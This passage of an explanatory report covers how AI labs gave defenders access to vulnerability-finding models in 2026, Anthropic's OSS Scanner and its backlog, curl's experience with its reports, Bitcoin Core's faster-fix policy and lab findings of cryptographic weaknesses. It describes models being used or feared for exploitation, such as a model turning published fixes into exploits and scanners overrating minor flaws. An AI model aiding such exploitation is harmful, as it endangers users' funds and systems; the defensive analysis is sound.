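| Record of private disclosure | First-time researchers | Report small flaws and keep the big ones |

Requiring applicants to meet every criterion would exclude most thieves, but also most volunteers. A lab could instead accept different combinations, such as a signed release key plus a sponsor for a pseudonymous maintainer, or a legal identity plus a disclosure record for an independent researcher.

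How strictly a lab should screen applicants depends on the harm done by rejecting an honest defender and by admitting a thief. Let p be the share of thieves among similar applicants, B the loss that an honest defender would prevent with access, and H the extra harm that a thief would do with it. Admitting the group makes sense when (1 − p) · B is greater than p · H. If H were 50 times B, an invented ratio, the lab should admit groups in which fewer than one applicant in 51 is a thief. B and H should include only the difference that access makes, because rejected applicants, whether thieves or honest volunteers, can still download Kimi K3.

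The ratio also depends on the kind of access the lab grants. A thief who can only read suggested repairs for one project does less harm than one who can ask for exploits against any target, so the lab can accept weaker proof for limited access. It could then help a new volunteer at once and ask for more evidence before allowing more dangerous work.

Labs have a reason to be stricter than this calculation justifies. Newspapers would name Anthropic if a thief used Mythos to empty thousands of wallets. But if Anthropic rejected the volunteer who would have found the flaw first, probably nobody would ever know, and the wallets' owners would bear the loss. Publishing the number of rejections and letting someone outside the lab hear appeals would make mistaken rejections easier to see.

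## What followed: free scans, faster fixes and requests to share findings

OpenAI and Anthropic both widened access after 10 August, but for defenders in general rather than crypto firms in particular. OpenAI's Daybreak tiers had come out on the day of the open letter. On 21 August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, and announced a Defender Advantage Fund with $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security work. Eleven days is hardly long enough to prepare a product and a fund of that size, so the letter probably had little influence on either.

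The fund came closest to meeting the signatories' request for computing resources. It was far larger than the $4 million in cash that Anthropic had donated to open-source security organisations in the spring, but its credits only pay for running Claude. A project that already has a long list of flaws may have more use for money to pay a programmer.

### The letter of 27 August

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations published a second open letter, "A call for collective action on cyber defense", on 27 August. Google also signed it, according to *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* (Washenko, 2026). The signatories warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI.

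Most of their advice concerned ordinary security. Sabin (2026), in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, reports that they asked every organisation to fix its worst weaknesses, security companies to share what they know about attackers, and governments to pay for defence. They also wanted frontier AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major cyber incidents, along with money, training and practical help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the signatories, so they were largely asking this of themselves. Sabin noted that no signatory made a commitment, set a deadline or promised a particular investment.

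Crypto companies could claim little from this letter. The signatories were mainly worried about hospitals, water treatment plants and the like, and CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense* says the effort is intended to help critical infrastructure operators that lack resources. Financial services companies signed, but neither Sabin nor CircleID mentions a crypto firm. A large exchange could argue, as Payward did, that it is critical infrastructure, but a volunteer who maintains a wallet library would find that much harder.

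The August group also asked for access for less of the time, only during major incidents, whereas the crypto signatories had wanted standing access. The first Coldcard sweep was over before anyone knew there was an incident. Access to a strong model that afternoon might have helped Coinkite work out sooner which newer devices were affected, but most of the stolen coins were already gone.

### Giving a model and giving its findings

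Claude Security gave Anthropic's customers Mythos 5's findings but not access to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also building Mythos 5 into its partners' security products on the same terms.

A developer who has the model can follow up a suspicion by asking whether a stranger could reach a certain function, and can have the model attack her patch before she releases it. Someone who gets only findings depends on the lab having asked the right question, which is a drawback with a flaw like Coldcard's that broad searches kept missing.

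However, sharing findings also has advantages. The maintainer does not need a computing budget or skill in directing a model, and the lab can be less strict about whom it admits.

The arrangement gives one AI lab knowledge of many unfixed vulnerabilities. The lab decides which projects to scan first and how quickly to pass on the results, and it has to keep them secure in the meantime.

### OSS Scanner

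On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that gives open-source projects findings but not access to the model. The company borrowed the idea from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. Projects that join get an initial scan, then further scans for newly introduced flaws and old ones that earlier scans missed.

According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for established projects with a critical effect on infrastructure or users' security. Anthropic gives weight to whether a program handles input from strangers and how many people and other projects depend on it. It also considers the project's age, how often its code changes, its licence and which sectors rely on it.

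New projects don't usually qualify. Neither do forks, which are copies of a project that developers work on separately, unless they differ substantially from the original. The rule on forks matters in crypto because many coins began as copies of Bitcoin's code. Zcash would presumably qualify, since its shielded pools are unlike anything in Bitcoin. A coin that changed little of Bitcoin's code probably wouldn't, although it may still contain flaws that Bitcoin Core has since fixed.

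A core maintainer applies by adding the project to a public list on the code-hosting site GitHub. Nethermind, the Ethereum node program in which Octane's AI had found a serious bug, and ZEUS, a mobile Lightning wallet, applied. Nethermind looks like the stronger candidate because it exchanges data with strangers' computers and a large share of Ethereum's validators run it. ZEUS also handles data from strangers, but few other programs depend on it. Anthropic decides case by case, and it isn't clear whether it has admitted either project.

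Each report describes a suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, with a proposed fix if the model has one. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, adds that maintainers can tell Anthropic what to test, which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. A wallet developer could say that anything from another node is hostile but the owner's own settings file is not. That should spare her many reports of flaws that owners could exploit only against themselves.

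No one at Anthropic checks these reports before maintainers receive them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites a review backlog as the reason. In six months, the company's models had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would have taken almost two more years, even if the models had found nothing else. Without this review, maintainers get reports sooner but have to check for themselves whether the findings are correct.

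Anthropic had penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, check a sample of 97 findings from an early version of the scanner. The findings were of high or critical severity and came from 48 projects. Eighty-five findings met Anthropic's standard for coordinated disclosure, 11 were genuine but repeated a known problem or another finding, and one was invalid.

This is an impressive result, but the sample contained only the more serious findings, so it gives little idea of how well the scanner handles minor ones. Pogorelec quotes one experienced recipient of the reports, Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Arapov called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling", but said Anthropic's were as good as people's and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports that came with a working exploit, because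 an engineer can verify them at once.

Maintainers often have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. Unreviewed reports from OSS Scanner carry no such deadline, though one may start if Anthropic later validates the finding. Projects can also pause the reports or leave.

### How the scans measure up to the August requests

OSS Scanner covers some of what the crypto signatories had wanted, and Anthropic's October access tiers cover some of the rest.

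| Request in August | OSS Scanner | Other offers by December |
|---|---|---|
| Standing trusted access | No, maintainers get reports only | Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue admit individuals |
| Early access to new models | Not promised | Mainly for selected organisations |
| Enough computing power | Anthropic pays, and decides how often to scan | $35 million in Claude credits for open-source work |
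| Secure environment for unpublished code | No, it scans open-source repositories | Anthropic is preparing customer-controlled storage for eligible organisations |
| Small projects and independent developers | Only established and important projects | Individuals can apply to both labs |
| Direct contact with security teams | Reports by e-mail, and maintainers can send guidance and feedback | Available to some partners |

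Early access is the hardest of these to judge. Anthropic promises scans by its "strongest models" without naming them, so a project might benefit from an unreleased model without its maintainer knowing. The maintainer could not plan for that, so it would not provide the predictable head start the signatories had argued for.

The service also comes with a condition that the signatories had not foreseen. Anthropic intends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A volunteer who is behind on those reports would only fall further behind. The condition is sensible, but the crypto projects with the fewest people, which the Bitcoin Policy Institute had been most concerned about, are the least likely to meet it.

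GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried a different approach in a pilot. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how the two companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six projects, an average of 16 or 17 each. This is easier for maintainers, but it requires the kind of checking that Anthropic had found it couldn't do fast enough.

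### More reports than repairs

The best account of receiving OSS Scanner's reports comes from outside crypto. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program and library for transferring data that a huge number of products use. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the e-mail that arrived early on 5 November with 45 supposed security vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic's system had rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the others as low.

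Curl's maintainers worked through the 45 over the following days. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as bugs without security consequences. Three were not bugs. The last mistook correct code for an error, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

Curl's 11% confirmation rate isn't directly comparable with the 85 out of 97 in Anthropic's check. The penetration testers in that check looked only at findings of high or critical severity, while nearly all of curl's were minor. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Of the 45 reports to curl, 41 (about 91%) pointed to a real problem. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but far too often labelled problems as vulnerabilities.

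Crypto developers might get more serious findings from the same scanner, because many wallets have not had the decades of close scrutiny that curl has. Each report would still take about as much work to handle, and even a free scan can take more work than its findings justify. Some of the patches proposed for curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Two weeks after the e-mail, 11 of the bugs were still open. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

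Anthropic's own records show a similar backlog on a larger scale. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the vulnerabilities that its models have found in open-source software. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
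| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the reported findings went through the outside firms first. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers without outside confirmation, and these findings likely include some false alarms.

About one in eight reported findings had a patch. Maintainers will eventually patch more, since repairs take time and many of the reports were recent. The number of candidates had grown by almost 9,000 since the launch post in early October, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more.

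VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, reads the figures more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, because it uses the entries in Anthropic's public ledger rather than the dashboard's total. It also reports that duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November. VulnCheck believes that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the flaw first. This is plausible, but VulnCheck also says that Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so part of the increase may be late bookkeeping.

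VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the low count could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time or that attackers have exploited others undetected.

In June, the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* had already argued that AI labs were exposing flaws faster than anyone could sort through them, and that the labs had to do more to help. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says the company now considers how many reports a maintainer already has before sending more. This reduces the load on maintainers, but flaws stay in the code while Anthropic delays reporting them.

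The August letter's signatories had assumed that finding flaws was the main difficulty. That may still be true for well-staffed companies, but by November the main difficulty for volunteers had partly shifted to checking and fixing flaws, where a stronger model helps less.

### Releasing fixes sooner

Rediscovery is a particular problem for Bitcoin Core, because its disclosure procedure relied on keeping flaws secret for a long time. After a private report, the developers would release the fix in a new version without drawing attention to its purpose. They disclosed low-severity flaws about two weeks after releasing the fixed version. For medium- and high-severity flaws, they waited until they no longer supported any affected version, which took about a year. They handled critical flaws case by case.

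The long wait made sense because the developers cannot update anyone's node, and attackers could have used an early announcement to disrupt people who upgraded late. But secrecy protects slow upgraders only until someone else finds the flaw or works out what the repair is for.

AI makes both more likely, as GLM-5.3 showed when it turned Firefox's published fixes into exploits.

In October 2026 Bitcoin Core adopted a policy of releasing fixes sooner for flaws that AI can easily rediscover. Developers used to be able to assume that only they and the person who privately reported a flaw knew about it, so they could release the fix along with other changes. If a cheap model can find the same flaw in an afternoon, they have to assume that thieves have found it too, and that delaying the fix mostly gives thieves more time to exploit it.

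The policy gives reviewers less time with each fix, and a hasty mistake in the rules for accepting transactions could split the network. Anyone who sees an unexpected new version can also infer that something urgent needed repair. Much of the policy depends on how the developers judge whether a flaw is easy to rediscover. They could test this by giving the code to several widely available models without a hint, but one run that missed the flaw would prove little, as the contradictory Coldcard results suggest.

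Curl's maintainers now go further with minor flaws by putting reports of them on a public page straight away, so that anyone can comment or propose a repair. This gives a short-staffed project help from some readers. Immediate publication would be reckless for a flaw that lets a stranger empty a wallet, but it might suit the many small crashes that AI scans find in Bitcoin software.

Companies that run a live service can also suspend it. Boltz, which lets people swap bitcoin between the main blockchain and networks such as Lightning, halted its bridge. A halt keeps new money away from a suspected flaw during the repair, but the company loses business and annoys customers. Bitcoin Core's developers cannot shut down their software this way, and a hardware wallet company cannot shut down wallets that customers already have.

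### The cryptography announcements of December

All these flaws were programming mistakes, which developers could fix by changing the code. In early December, attention turned to the mathematics behind the cryptography. If a cryptographic method is weak, every program that uses it is weak too, even if it has no bugs.

Rumours about AI and encryption had circulated for some weeks. On 30 November, Brooks (2026) reported in *Cryptographers Form Review Group Amid AI Encryption Rumors* that 21 cryptographers had formed a group to review possible breaks. At the time, there was no evidence that AI had broken Bitcoin or any other widely used system.

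On 2 December the US government confirmed part of the rumours. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They may be compatible, because spies can collect encrypted messages now and read them years later. A weakness that endangers nobody today can therefore still be serious for a government that needs to protect secrets.

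Neither notice named an affected method. Bitcoin fell by about 15% within a day and briefly traded at around $51,000.

#### The Bitcoin Security Consortium's request

The Bitcoin Security Consortium responded on 3 December by asking the government and the technology companies to share with Bitcoin's researchers and developers any AI-made findings in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break cryptographic methods. Nine companies, including the asset manager BlackRock, Fidelity Digital Assets, Coinbase and Strategy, had founded the consortium in July and promised $15 million over three years for research into Bitcoin's security.

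The consortium's argument resembled that of the August letter, which Coinbase and Strategy had also signed. It said that people worldwide rely on Bitcoin as financial infrastructure, so those who protect it should get the same information as the operators of other critical systems. It wanted this information shared through standard procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities, as bloomingbit's *Bitcoin Security Alliance Urges US to Share AI Cryptanalysis Findings* (2026) reports.

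This request was narrower than the one in August. The consortium wanted existing results, which the labs could share without giving it a model or relaxing any safeguards. Coinbase's access to Mythos probably did not help, because the labs had made the discoveries with unreleased models.

Standard procedures, however, do not suit this case well, because they rely on a few people preparing a patch in private. Replacing Bitcoin's signature method would take a public proposal, long discussion and the agreement of people who run nodes worldwide. The few developers who knew the secret would struggle to explain to everyone else why they should hurry. They could at least decide which work to do first and tell owners whether they had reason to worry.

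#### The labs' joint statement

Two days later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about the discoveries. Each lab had been testing models it had not yet released when its researchers, working independently of the other lab's, found that certain cryptographic methods used online were mathematically weak. The flaws are as old as the methods themselves. The labs said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and that both labs had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

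The labs also said that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Post-quantum methods are newer, use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before, and their critical systems sooner.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not say which methods are weak. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the labs have restricted access to the research, and Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish how they found the weaknesses. In October Anthropic had shared a model's findings while withholding the model, but in December the two labs withheld the findings as well.

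There is a fair case for this. As with Coldcard, knowing where to look helps greatly, so naming a weak algorithm could start a race among people with strong models. A mathematical weakness also takes far longer to fix than a bad setting. But the labs observed that American companies are not the only ones doing this research. That is a reason to replace weak methods quickly, but it also means the secret may not last. If it gets out, Bitcoin's developers would be among those who had no time to prepare.

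#### What is known about Bitcoin's exposure

Bitcoin owners authorise payments with digital signatures based on elliptic curves. Mining, which adds new blocks to the blockchain, uses a hash function called SHA-256. The Rupture Brief points out that the joint statement does not say whether the elliptic-curve mathematics is affected.

The consortium offered two weak reassurances. It correctly said that no published research shows how to break Bitcoin's signatures, but the research in question is unpublished. It also said that the authorities had not mentioned any weakness in SHA-256, though they had not named any other method either.

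Experts had disagreed about the risk to crypto wallets even before the announcements. On 7 October Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, warned that AI might break the mathematics behind Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets, in the worst case within months. Yehuda Lindell, Coinbase's head of cryptography, saw "no evidence whatsoever" that it had weakened, according to *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, advised people not to rush to move their money. The December statement confirms that AI has weakened some cryptography but does not specify whether that includes the mathematics behind these wallets, so it does not settle the disagreement.

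If someone did find a practical way to calculate private keys from public ones, some coins would be at risk before others. Many Bitcoin addresses show only a hash of the public key until the owner spends from them, so a thief would have no public key to start from. Stone, citing figures from the data firm Glassnode, reports that about 6.26 million bitcoin, some 31% of the supply, are held at addresses whose public keys are already visible.

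The labs' reassurance about post-quantum standards does not apply to Bitcoin, which has not adopted them. BIP-360, a proposal for quantum-resistant addresses, was still a draft in October. The consortium is paying for work on signatures built from hash functions. Whichever method Bitcoin adopts, owners will have to move their coins to new addresses themselves, as Coldcard's customers did in August.
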